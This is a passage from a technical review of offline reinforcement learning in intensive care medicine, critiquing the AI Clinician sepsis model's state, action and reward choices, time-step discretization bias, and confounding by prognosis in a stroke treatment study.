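A state has to summarize a patient's whole history. Gottesman and colleagues point out that to predict a patient's response to a vasopressor, a model might need the last dose, the total dose so far, or every dose with its time. The right choice depends on the clinical problem. Jeter and colleagues object that the AI Clinician's states leave out trends. A patient whose blood pressure is falling and one whose pressure is rising can have the same four-hour average and end up in the same state.

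To test how much such choices matter, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters with k-means, the algorithm behind the AI Clinician's states, and learned a sepsis policy from them. K-means starts from random points, so it can produce different clusters each time. When the researchers reran it four times on the same data, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments (±5 percentage points). With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14% (±2). Two policies choosing randomly among the 25 treatments would agree 4% of the time.

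Some of this disagreement may be harmless. If two neighbouring doses have almost the same estimated value, a small change in the clusters can switch the recommendation from one to the other with little harm to the patient. But then the data give little reason to prefer either dose. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models partly to allow for this variation, yet a doctor who used the system would see only one model's recommendations.

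If a state merges patients with different histories, even unlimited data may not determine a policy's value. For a single decision, *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves that the merged record determines the evaluation policy's value if and only if each action's importance weight, calculated from the full history, is the same for all histories in a state. The proof assumes that the full history leaves no unobserved confounders.

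Suppose a state combines equal numbers of patients with falling and rising blood pressure. Doctors toss a coin to decide who gets a drug, and 60% of patients survive whether or not they get it. For a policy that treats everyone, every treated patient has a weight of 2, and the estimated survival rate of 60% is correct. For a policy that treats only patients with falling pressure, treated patients should have a weight of 2 if their pressure is falling and 0 if it is rising, but the state doesn't distinguish them. Among treated patients, 60% survival could mean that everyone with falling pressure survived and 20% of the others did, or the reverse, and the same is true among untreated patients. Survival under this policy could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%, even though the coin tosses rule out confounding. If doctors had based treatment on the trend instead, merging the two groups would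 also have introduced confounding.

### Actions

The list of available actions affects what a program learns about each one. Gottesman and colleagues trained a program whose only choice was whether to intubate a patient, which means putting a tube into the windpipe so a machine can take over breathing. It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. The program had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

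The AI Clinician's 25 actions cover only fluids and vasopressors. If doctors often change the antibiotics when they start a vasopressor, the model's estimate of the vasopressor's effect will include the effect of the antibiotics. The actions also leave out how treatment was timed within each four-hour step. Because the vasopressor level is the highest dose in the step, ten minutes at a high dose counts the same as four hours at that dose. A litre of fluid given in fifteen minutes also counts the same as a litre spread over the whole step. A doctor therefore can't tell from a recommended action how fast to give the fluid or how long to keep the vasopressor at that dose.

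The recorded treatment may also differ from the one the patient received. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, list late charting, coding mistakes and orders that nobody carried out. Suppose 80% of patients survive with a drug and 60% without it, half of them receive it, and the record is wrong for 20% of patients in each group. Survival is then 76% among patients recorded as treated and 64% among the rest, so the drug's apparent benefit is 12 percentage points instead of 20. Bian and colleagues also raise the possibility that mistakes are more common for the sickest patients, which would make the distortion harder to predict.

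One proposed correction for misrecorded treatments uses the patient's next state as a second clue to which treatment was given. If blood pressure jumps after an entry of "no vasopressor", for example, someone may have given the drug after all. The correction requires that the entry be more informative than a guess, and that the entry, the reward and the next state be independent of one another given the current state and true treatment. The AI Clinician's reward doesn't meet the second condition because it depends entirely on whether the next state is death or discharge.

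### A drug given in the middle of a time step

Late charting can also move a treatment into the wrong time step, but dividing time into steps causes errors even when every entry is accurate. In a hypothetical case, a nurse records a patient's mean arterial pressure every half hour from midnight. The readings are 76, 74, 52, 50, 70, 76, 78 and 76 mmHg, and the recommended minimum is 65. After the reading of 50 at 1:30, a doctor starts a vasopressor and the pressure recovers.

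The average for the four hours is 69, which looks normal. Jeter and colleagues describe this situation and warn that the AI Clinician could learn from it that patients with normal pressure should get vasopressors. Researchers can pair the average with the treatment in two ways, and both misrepresent what happened. If the average pressure was 76 in the four hours before midnight and 77 in the four hours after 4 a.m., the record becomes:

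| Pairing | State before the decision | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and action from the same window | 69 | Vasopressor | 77 |
| State from the window before the action | 76 | Vasopressor | 69 |

The first pairing has *look-ahead* bias because the state includes the effects of the action. Four of the eight readings came after the drug, and without them the average would have been 63. A program at the bedside would have to choose a treatment before those readings existed.

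The usual remedy is the second pairing, which uses only measurements taken before the action's window. But it can cause *inversion*, in which the trigger for a treatment appears as its result. The doctor gave the drug because the pressure had dropped to 50. In the record, the pressure was 76 when the doctor gave the drug and then fell to 69, so a program could wrongly infer that vasopressors lower blood pressure.

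Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, classify this problem as a form of confounding. The doctor responded to particular readings at particular times, and averaging removes those readings from the record. They simulated a quantity that swings up and down, and an action that they could make more likely after low readings. They then estimated the action's effect from averages over windows of 1, 10, 20 and 25 steps. All the estimates were accurate when the action didn't depend on earlier readings. When it depended on them strongly, the two widest windows gave the effect the wrong sign, even though the models were given the exact time of every action and the correct value of everything except the action's effect. A continuous-time model that used the individual readings recovered the true effect.

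### The insulin experiments

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how common inversion is in hospital records and how it affects learned policies. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 had converted their data to regular time steps. Only one of the other seven explicitly modelled irregular gaps between decisions.

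The researchers began with 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin drips in MIMIC-IV, a successor to the database behind the AI Clinician. They looked for doctors' reactions to abnormal blood glucose and found 39,342 cases in which a reading above 10 mmol/L preceded an increase in insulin, typically by 14 minutes. In another 2,049, a reading below 3.9 mmol/L preceded a reduction or a stop, typically by 8 minutes. They then divided the records into windows of one to four hours and took the state for each insulin decision from the window before it. In more than 70% of the cases, the glucose reading and the insulin change it prompted fell in the same window, so the reading appears to come after the change. This share rose with the length of the window. Averaging within windows also hid many episodes of high and low glucose, and it often merged several insulin decisions into one.

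These reactions are so fast that most pairs will share a window of any practical length. If a reaction takes 14 minutes and windows start at arbitrary times, both events have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour window and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour window. But the 70% figure probably overstates how often the record is misleading, because Frost and colleagues count every pair that shares a window as inverted. If glucose had already been high for hours, the preceding window would also show it, and the increase in insulin would still look like a response to high glucose.

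To see how the distortion affects treatment, the researchers ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of insulin algorithms. They used 18 patients for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test. They changed the simulator so that the gap between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours. A competent but imperfect program acted as the clinician and produced a record of 10 million steps.

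The researchers made four versions of this record. One kept the original decision times. Another treated every 10 minutes as a separate decision, so a dose held for an hour became six decisions. The other two averaged the data over 2-hour and 4-hour windows. They trained policies on each version using simple imitation of the simulated clinician, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning. They repeated each training run 50 times and tested the resulting policies in the simulator, with a reward for keeping glucose in a healthy range and a large penalty for dangerously high or low levels.

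Both forms of Q-learning did substantially better than the simulated clinician when trained on the original times. Performance fell with 10-minute decisions, fell further with 2-hour windows and was worst with 4-hour windows. Every kind of policy trained on 4-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original times. Imitation also did much worse when trained on averaged data, and nearly all its simulated stays ended early because glucose had reached an extreme level.

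Evaluation on the averaged records did not reveal the problem. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate for the two forms of Q-learning when the record kept the original times or used 10-minute decisions, but on the averaged records it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved in the simulator. Frost and colleagues say this is probably because the policies chose actions that looked good only because of the averaging, and an evaluation model trained on the same averages overestimates those actions too.

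The size of the loss may not carry over to hospitals. Frost and colleagues note that their simulated patients had far fewer measurements than real ones, so averaging may have removed a larger share of the useful information. The simulated gaps between decisions were random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. They also didn't test methods like the AI Clinician's, which learn a model of how patients move between states, and they never ran the four-hour policies on a four-hour schedule. These policies learned from four-hour averages but had to act every 10 minutes in one version of the test and at irregular gaps of up to two hours in the other. This mismatch, rather than inversion, may explain some of the loss and some of the overestimate. But doctors don't work to a four-hour schedule either, so a hospital would face a similar mismatch.

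Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and using a *semi-Markov* model, in which the gap between decisions can vary. The target for a decision that lasts $\Delta t$ steps is

$$y=r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where $r$ is the discounted reward collected during the gap and $V(s')$ the value of the state at the next decision. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 10-minute step, the next state's value counts for 94% after an hour and 89% after two. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) shows how to adapt any offline method that learns values in this way, and applies the approach to warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

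Fitting a semi-Markov model still requires the times of the decisions. The simulated record marked every decision, including those to leave the dose unchanged. A hospital record shows when a dose changed, but usually not when a doctor checked the patient and chose to change nothing, so researchers who keep the original times must still choose what counts as a decision.

### Should sepsis studies use four-hour steps?

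Jeter and colleagues accept four-hour summaries for things that change slowly, such as white blood cell counts. They object that heart rate, blood pressure and urine output can change dramatically within four hours, and that patients who deteriorate this quickly are the ones who most need treatment. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse". They call it an initial trade-off between data availability and the ability to model sudden changes, and say later versions may use shorter steps.

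They also argue that the AI Clinician was never meant to react quickly to low blood pressure. In their view, the systems other teams are building to give fluid or vasopressors whenever pressure drops only automate what guidelines already recommend. The AI Clinician was meant to address open questions, such as which patients need vasopressors and when to start them. This is a reasonable account of their aims, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a record that doesn't show the drop in pressure before a vasopressor is poor evidence about when to start one.

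Shorter steps, however, contain fewer new measurements, so researchers must carry more old ones forward. They also add decisions to each stay, so fewer patients have treatment that matches a new policy throughout.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, of which 5.9% ended in death. They defined fluid doses per hour so that the levels meant the same thing at every step size, and trained policies with batch-constrained Q-learning. They then scored policies for each step size on test data at all four sizes. Survival earned 100 and death 0, and the doctors' policy had a value of 94.09. For the more stable of their two training methods, the weighted importance sampling estimates were as follows, with the effective sample size in brackets:

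| Policy's step | 1-hour test data | 2-hour test data | 4-hour test data | 8-hour test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 93.5 (74) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 95.2 (81) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 91.4 (45) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 91.8 (81) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour policies performed best overall and were the most stable. The evidence is weak. 15 of the 16 confidence intervals include the doctors' value, and the four-hour policies have the highest estimate on one-hour data but the lowest on two-hour data. The pattern across step sizes was also different with the other training method.

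The comparison also can't measure the main advantage of short steps, which is that a policy can respond sooner to changes in the patient. To score a one-hour policy on four-hour data, Sun and Tang had to repeat its first recommendation for the other three hours, because the four-hour record no longer contained the states in between. The policy could not respond to a drop in blood pressure during the second hour, for example. Their scores also come entirely from past records divided into fixed steps, with each state taken from the window before the action. Frost and colleagues prepared their averaged data the same way, and evaluation on those data rated poor policies highly.

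The criticism of four-hour steps is stronger than the case for any particular replacement. One-hour steps would reveal more of the sudden drops in blood pressure that Jeter and colleagues worry about. But doctors often react within minutes, so many of the readings that prompted a treatment would still fall in the same step as the treatment.

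## Choosing the reward: survival, blood pressure and disability scores

Researchers also have to choose the reward. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward a program optimises and the goal researchers want that reward to express.

Some rewards leave out part of the goal. The AI Clinician receives a reward of +100 for any patient who is alive after 90 days, whether that patient is back at work or on dialysis, so a treatment that protects the kidneys without improving survival gets no extra reward.

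Other rewards use a proxy for the goal, a measurement that usually improves when the patient does but can also improve when the patient does not. Blood pressure is a proxy for recovery from shock, but a large dose of vasopressor can raise it in a patient who still dies.

A reward can also mostly reflect how ill patients were before treatment began. This is an estimation problem, since it can happen even when the reward expresses the goal perfectly, but the choice of reward affects how severe it is. It can make one policy look better than another even when the treatments make no difference.

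### Survival or blood pressure?

Jeter and colleagues object that the AI Clinician's reward ignores blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors to correct low blood pressure in the short term, while also trying to prevent later harm such as kidney injury. Jeter and colleagues argue that without a reward for blood pressure, the program can't learn how the doses affect blood pressure.

Komorowski and colleagues reply that they chose 90-day survival because it is "what matters to patients". They argue that nobody knows the best blood pressure for a patient with sepsis, and that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels has sometimes worsened survival in trials. They add that doctors often give too much fluid to improve these measurements, and that senior doctors warn junior ones against "making the numbers look good".

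The program can learn more than Jeter and colleagues claim. If untreated low blood pressure leads to more deaths, states with low pressure will have low values, and policy iteration will favour actions that lead out of them. The harder problem is that each patient provides only one outcome for about 14 decisions. A reward for blood pressure would arrive within hours and be much easier to learn from.

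But adding such a reward means deciding how much survival to trade for normal blood pressure. Suppose the program earns 5 points for every step with normal pressure, or 70 points over 14 steps. Survival and death differ by 200 points. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always keeps pressure normal would therefore score higher than one that never does, as long as its survival rate was less than 35 percentage points lower.

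Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to reward progress without changing the goal in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Each state $s$ gets a score $\Phi(s)$, for example 10 for normal pressure and 0 for low pressure, death or discharge. At each step, the program receives an extra reward $F$ that depends on the change in score:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),\qquad \sum_t \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=-\Phi(s_0)$$

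The program gains about 10 points when a patient's pressure recovers and loses them when it falls again or the stay ends. The total of these points depends only on the patient's first state $s_0$, which no policy can change, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The points help programs that learn gradually, but they would make no difference to the AI Clinician, because policy iteration already finds the best policy for its estimated model. If that policy neglects low blood pressure, the more likely causes are in the model, such as four-hour averages that hide the drop in pressure.

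The trials support a narrower claim than the one Komorowski and colleagues make. They cite two blood pressure trials as evidence of worse survival, but one of these, SEPSISPAM (2014), found no difference in mortality between high and low targets, according to the review *Optimizing Mean Arterial Pressure Targets for Septic Shock Patients With Chronic Hypertension*. *Optimal target blood pressure in critically ill adult patients with vasodilatory shock* (Yoshimoto, Fukui and colleagues, 2022) combined three trials with 3,357 patients and also found no significant difference (risk ratio 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.16).

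A later Japanese trial, OPTPRESS, compared mean arterial pressure targets of 80–85 and 65–70 mmHg in patients aged 65 or older with septic shock. *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*, a further analysis of the trial's data, reports that the higher target didn't reduce mortality.

These results are a good reason not to reward every increase in blood pressure. But the lower targets in these trials were 60 to 70 mmHg, so the trials don't show that it is safe to leave a patient at 50 mmHg. Wieruszewski and Jozwiak (2026), in *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock*, warn that critically low pressure can cause irreversible organ damage and death. Komorowski and colleagues are right to prefer survival to a blood pressure target as the main goal, and Jeter and colleagues are right that hours of untreated low pressure would be alarming.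 A penalty for leaving very low pressure untreated would address that concern without rewarding high pressure.

### A penalty for hazardous doses

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), including Komorowski, Gordon and Faisal from the original team, added penalties of this kind to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, and counted how often they occurred in clinicians' treatment at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III. Two definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

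| Hazard | Decision points at risk | Hazardous decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose, with pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Highest fluid dose, with pressure of 75 or more, high central venous pressure and a fluid surplus above 10 litres | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

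Festor and colleagues report a total of 21,489 hazardous decisions by clinicians, or 2.2% of all decision points. One decision can meet two definitions, so the rows may sum to more than the total. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 hazardous decisions. It did significantly better than clinicians on every hazard except withholding fluid from patients with low central venous pressure, where the difference wasn't significant. The test treats all decision points as independent, although many come from the same patient, so it overstates the certainty of these differences.

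The AI Clinician left low blood pressure untreated less often than the doctors did, which is some evidence against the fear that a program with a survival-only reward would neglect it. But the comparison assumes that the doctors were making mistakes. Patients whose low pressure was left untreated tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, and Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some doctors had probably stopped trying to prolong the lives of dying patients. Others may have wanted an unusually high pressure, for example to maintain blood flow after a brain haemorrhage. Anyone who infers doctors' goals from their actions has the same difficulty telling mistakes from deliberate choices.

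The researchers then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, so avoiding one counts the same as a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. They chose 30 by trial and error because it was large enough to change the program's recommendations. They didn't measure how much harm the hazardous decisions did, so the size of the penalty has no clinical basis.

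The retrained program made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 6% fewer than the original and 12% fewer than the clinicians. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. The reduction in hazardous decisions is modest for such a large penalty. If the program still used the original 750 states, this may be because a patient with a pressure of 54 can share a state with patients at 60, and the program must recommend the same treatment for all of them.

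Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the program safer without substantially reducing its performance. They base the claim about performance on estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. These figures are hard to believe. A value of 0 means that half the patients died, but Komorowski and colleagues reported a mortality of 22.5% in the original data, which Festor and colleagues extracted in the same way. A value of 99.5 means that almost nobody would die. If the discount factor was still 0.99, a patient who survives a 14-step stay earns only about 88. The resampled estimates for the original policy also had both quartiles at 99.5, and importance sampling can produce such a result when a few survivors with short stays hold nearly all the weight.

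The drop from 99.5 to 90 would be ambiguous even if the estimates were accurate, because the retrained policy's value includes the penalties. If we ignore discounting, the drop could mean about one hazardous decision for every three patients with no change in survival, or no hazardous decisions and a survival rate almost 5 percentage points lower. Researchers who add a penalty should therefore report estimated survival separately.

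### Three rewards, three winners

*Position*, the 2024 study with more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, compares three rewards. The first gives +100 for leaving hospital alive and −100 for death. The second gives intermediate rewards based on SOFA, an organ-failure score, and ±15 at the end. The third uses NEWS2, an early-warning score calculated mainly from vital signs, and ranges from −1 for death to 0.

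The researchers trained four reinforcement learning methods with each reward, along with a program that imitates doctors. For comparison, they included policies that ignore the patient's condition altogether. These are some of the weighted importance sampling estimates, where higher is better within each column:

| Policy | Survival | SOFA | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
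| Never treat | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Random, all actions equally likely | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| Random, with the doctors' overall frequencies | 86.87 | **16.43** | **−3.78** |
| Imitation of doctors | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| Deep Q-learning | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
| Conservative Q-learning | **89.37** | 13.84 | −4.10 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |

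Conservative Q-learning scores highest with the survival reward, and random treatment scores highest with the other two. Both random policies beat the clinicians in every column. *Position* treats such results as a warning that the evaluation method is unreliable, since doctors should do better than chance.

Three of the policies have the same survival value, 84.29. This is 100 × 0.99¹⁷, the discounted reward for one patient surviving an 18-step stay, given the study's discount factor of 0.99. The second random policy's value of 86.87 is 100 × 0.99¹⁴, the reward for surviving a 15-step stay. It seems that a single survivor, or a few with stays of equal length, held practically all the weight in each of these estimates, so much of the table compares the outcomes of a handful of patients.

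The choice of estimator matters just as much. With the survival reward, always giving the highest dose of both drugs scores −89.05 by weighted importance sampling, the worst result. The doubly robust estimates put all ten policies between −0.95 and −0.35, and always giving the highest dose comes second. The value model behind these estimates predicted the final ±100 poorly, with errors clustered around 100. The errors didn't cluster this way with the NEWS2 reward, probably because it changes more smoothly, but a reward that is easier to predict may still be further from what patients want.

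Because so few patients determine the estimates, the changes in ranking are weak evidence about the rewards. Each program's agreement with the doctors is better evidence that the reward matters, because measuring it doesn't require estimating outcomes. Deep Q-learning's agreement with the doctors, measured by an F1 score from 0 to 1, was 0.20 after training with the survival reward, 0.17 with SOFA and 0.06 with NEWS2. So the same method learned noticeably different treatments from the same patients when the reward changed. It also did best relative to the other methods with NEWS2, where it agreed with doctors least.

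### Prognosis inside the reward

The stroke study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* concerns rewards that mostly reflect how ill patients were on arrival. It covers 44,894 patients with ischaemic stroke (a blocked artery in the brain) admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals from April 2018 onwards. Doctors chose among six combinations of drugs, mainly ones that prevent clots and lower cholesterol, in the acute phase and again at discharge.

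The reward came from the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death, three months after the stroke:

$$r=-\frac{\text{mRS}}{6}-0.3\,[\text{death}]+0.1\,[\text{mRS}\le 1]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A smaller reward for early changes in symptoms was usually zero because about 80% of patients lacked the necessary measurement. About 4,900 other patients had no three-month score, and their strokes had been more severe on average. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) proposes a correction for rewards whose value affects whether they are recorded, as when patients who feel worse skip a follow-up.

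The study trained a policy with conservative Q-learning and compared it with the doctors' policy by fitted Q-evaluation. The learned policy appeared better by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). The next version of the reward subtracted 0.2 if a patient's symptoms clearly worsened within 72 hours, and the apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale is worth about 0.167, so the gains amount to only 4% and 6% of a point.

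The study then tested whether the gains came from treatment or from prognosis. A machine learning model predicted each patient's three-month disability from 743 characteristics, none of which described the treatment. Its predictions accounted for 70% of the variation in the outcome. The new reward counts only the difference between the actual and the predicted score:

$$r=-\frac{\text{mRS}-\hat f(x_0)}{6}$$

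Here $\hat f(x_0)$ is the predicted score for a patient with baseline characteristics $x_0$. If two patients both end up with a score of 3, the one with a predicted score of 4 earns +0.17 and the one with a predicted score of 1 earns −0.33. The study did the same for the penalty, using each patient's predicted risk of early deterioration. The estimated gains over doctors were:

| Penalty for early deterioration | Actual disability score | Actual minus predicted score |
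|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0069 | +0.0033 (p = 0.132) |
| Actual deterioration | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Actual minus predicted deterioration | – | +0.0025 (p = 0.291) |

Removing prognosis from both parts of the reward left a gain of 0.0025, no longer distinguishable from zero. Removing it only from the disability score made the policy look worse than the doctors, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Correcting a problem in only one part of a reward can evidently produce a misleading result in the opposite direction.

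Prognosis can be mistaken for a treatment effect. In a hypothetical example, two drugs are equally good. Patients with mild strokes average a reward of −0.1 and patients with severe strokes average −0.6, whichever drug they receive. Doctors give drug A to 80 of 100 mild patients and 20 of 100 severe ones, and drug B to the rest. Patients on drug A then average −0.2 and those on drug B average −0.5. If the evaluation model doesn't account for severity, giving everyone drug A seems to improve on the doctors' average of −0.35 by 0.15. Subtracting each patient's expected reward given their severity leaves an average of zero for both drugs, and the apparent improvement disappears.

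With a perfect evaluation, however, the subtraction would change nothing. For any policy $\pi$ and outcome $Y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Y-\hat f(X_0)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(X_0)\big]$$

Treatment can't change a patient's condition on arrival, so the last term is the same for every policy and cancels when we compare two policies. If the estimated gain changes, the evaluation may not have fully accounted for baseline severity. This is plausible here, since the policy's state contained 421 features and the prognosis model used 743.

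The fall from 0.0069 to 0.0033 may have other causes. The study trained a new policy for each reward, so the figures in the table describe different policies. The new reward also dropped the extra terms for death and good recovery.

A second test, which used disability after one year, avoids the last of these problems. Among 35,744 patients with a one-year score, the apparent gain was 0.0133 (p = 0.001) when the reward was each patient's result minus the average score. It fell to −0.0004 (p = 0.843) when the reward was the result minus that patient's predicted score. This is stronger evidence that prognosis was responsible, although the patients came from the same registry and most were also in the first test.

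Two further analyses in the study didn't use reinforcement learning. In one, the apparent benefit of statins, which lower cholesterol, shrank by 75% after the same subtraction. The other measured repeat strokes directly and found no significant reduction from any of the treatments it compared. Anti-clotting drugs mainly prevent further strokes and do less to restore lost function, so disability after three months is also a weak proxy for what they are supposed to do.

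### Why the E-value missed it

Medical researchers often use an E-value to judge how easily an unobserved confounder could explain a result. It is the smallest risk ratio that such a factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the formula is

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

If treated patients are twice as likely to recover, the E-value is about 3.4. The stroke study reports an E-value of 18.37 for its gain of 0.0101, which seems to mean that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain the gain.

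But the study's explanation for the gain doesn't require a hidden factor. The registry recorded how severe each stroke was, and that information entered the estimate through the reward. An E-value applies to factors missing from the analysis, so it can't show whether the analysis properly handled the severity that hospitals recorded.

The E-value also depends on the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the gain, because the study converted the difference in value to a risk ratio using $RR=\exp(|\text{gain}|/\text{standard error})$. The study had 15 estimates, from five splits of the data and three random seeds, but treated them as three independent results when calculating the standard error. Treating all 15 as independent raises the E-value from 18 to 302, even though the gain is the same. The study acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard, and neither E-value should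 be taken as reassuring.

### A stress test

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* describes the subtraction as a stress test, not an estimate of the treatment's causal effect. The usual causal method, double machine learning, predicts both the outcome and the treatment from baseline characteristics, then relates the unpredicted parts of the two. The study did only the first half because nearly everyone received a statin, which left too little unpredicted variation in treatment for the second half.

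The subtraction can also remove part of a real benefit. If nearly all patients of a certain kind receive a drug that works, their predicted outcomes already include its benefit, so their reward is small when they do as well as predicted. To measure this loss, the study added artificial treatment effects of known size to simulated outcomes and recovered 74% to 77% of that size. A separate calculation, which assumed that the treatment works equally well for everyone, put the loss at up to 27%. Correcting the gain of 0.0033 for a 27% loss gives 0.0045, which is still less than 3% of a point on the disability scale.

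The test also does not prove that the policy had no benefit. The 95% confidence interval around 0.0025 runs from about −0.002 to 0.007, so it includes the original gain of 0.0069 but excludes 0.0101, the figure that had looked most convincing.

The same test would be useful for sepsis. In the earlier example of mildly and severely ill patients, never giving either drug seemed to be worth 90 and the doctors' policy 68. The average reward was 90 for mild patients and −20 for severe ones. Subtracting these averages gives both policies a score of zero. But this doesn't show that the two policies are equally good, because the record still contains no severely ill patients who went untreated.

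## Why actions alone do not determine goals

Researchers set all the rewards in the previous section by deciding how much survival, blood pressure or disability should count. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from people's decisions instead. Economists do something similar, called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields independently developed much the same mathematics.

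Researchers can predict what people will do under familiar conditions by imitating the recorded behaviour, without inferring its goal. Inferring a reward becomes useful when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has changed so little that past behaviour can't show how buyers would respond to a cut. Economists inferred buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates. An inferred reward therefore has to be accurate for choices that nobody in the record faced.

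### From a reward to a probability, and back

To infer a goal from actions, researchers must assume something about how goals produce actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioural model. The simplest model says that people always choose a best action, but then a single slip is enough to rule out the true reward. Other common models say only that people choose better actions more often. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

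$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is, roughly, the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action $a$. The temperature $\lambda$ has the same units as the reward and determines how closely choices follow $Q$. Suppose fluid has a Q-value of 60 and a vasopressor 50. At a temperature of 10, the odds of choosing fluid are $e^{1}$, or 2.7 to 1, so the doctor gives fluid 73% of the time. At a temperature of 1 the doctor almost always gives fluid, and at 100 the doctor gives it 52% of the time.

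The formula describes someone who maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. For a single decision, this means choosing probabilities that maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. Setting the derivative to zero makes $\log\pi(a)$ equal to $Q(a)/\lambda$ plus a constant, which gives the formula above. In a sequence of decisions, $Q$ also has to include what happens later:

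$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s',a')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The term in brackets replaces the maximum over next actions in ordinary Q-learning, and it approaches that maximum as the temperature falls.

To infer the reward, an algorithm starts with a guess, calculates the Q-values and probabilities it implies, checks how likely the recorded actions are, and adjusts the guess to make them likelier:

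$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r}\sum_{n}\log\pi_{r}(a_n\mid s_n)$$

If 73 of 100 patients in some state received fluid and the rest received a vasopressor, then under the best-fitting reward the Q-value of fluid is one temperature unit higher than that of the vasopressor. Any two Q-values with this difference fit the choices in that state equally well, so those choices don't determine either value by itself.

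Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the doctor always picks the best option, but that random influences missing from the record make each option slightly more or less attractive each time. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that no record of states and actions can distinguish between the two explanations. The decisions to give 27 patients a vasopressor might therefore have been lapses, or there might have been good reasons for them. We assume for now that the record contains everything the demonstrator saw, though Bareinboim and colleagues relax this assumption by using causal diagrams.

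The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16% to 24%. This is good evidence that the method can be useful at very large scale. But a program can recommend routes that people like without representing why they like them. Skalse and Abate distinguish this use from trying to learn what a person really wants, for which the reasons matter.

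### Rewards that fit equally well

When Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, they showed that many rewards can explain the same behaviour even if the demonstrator always acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

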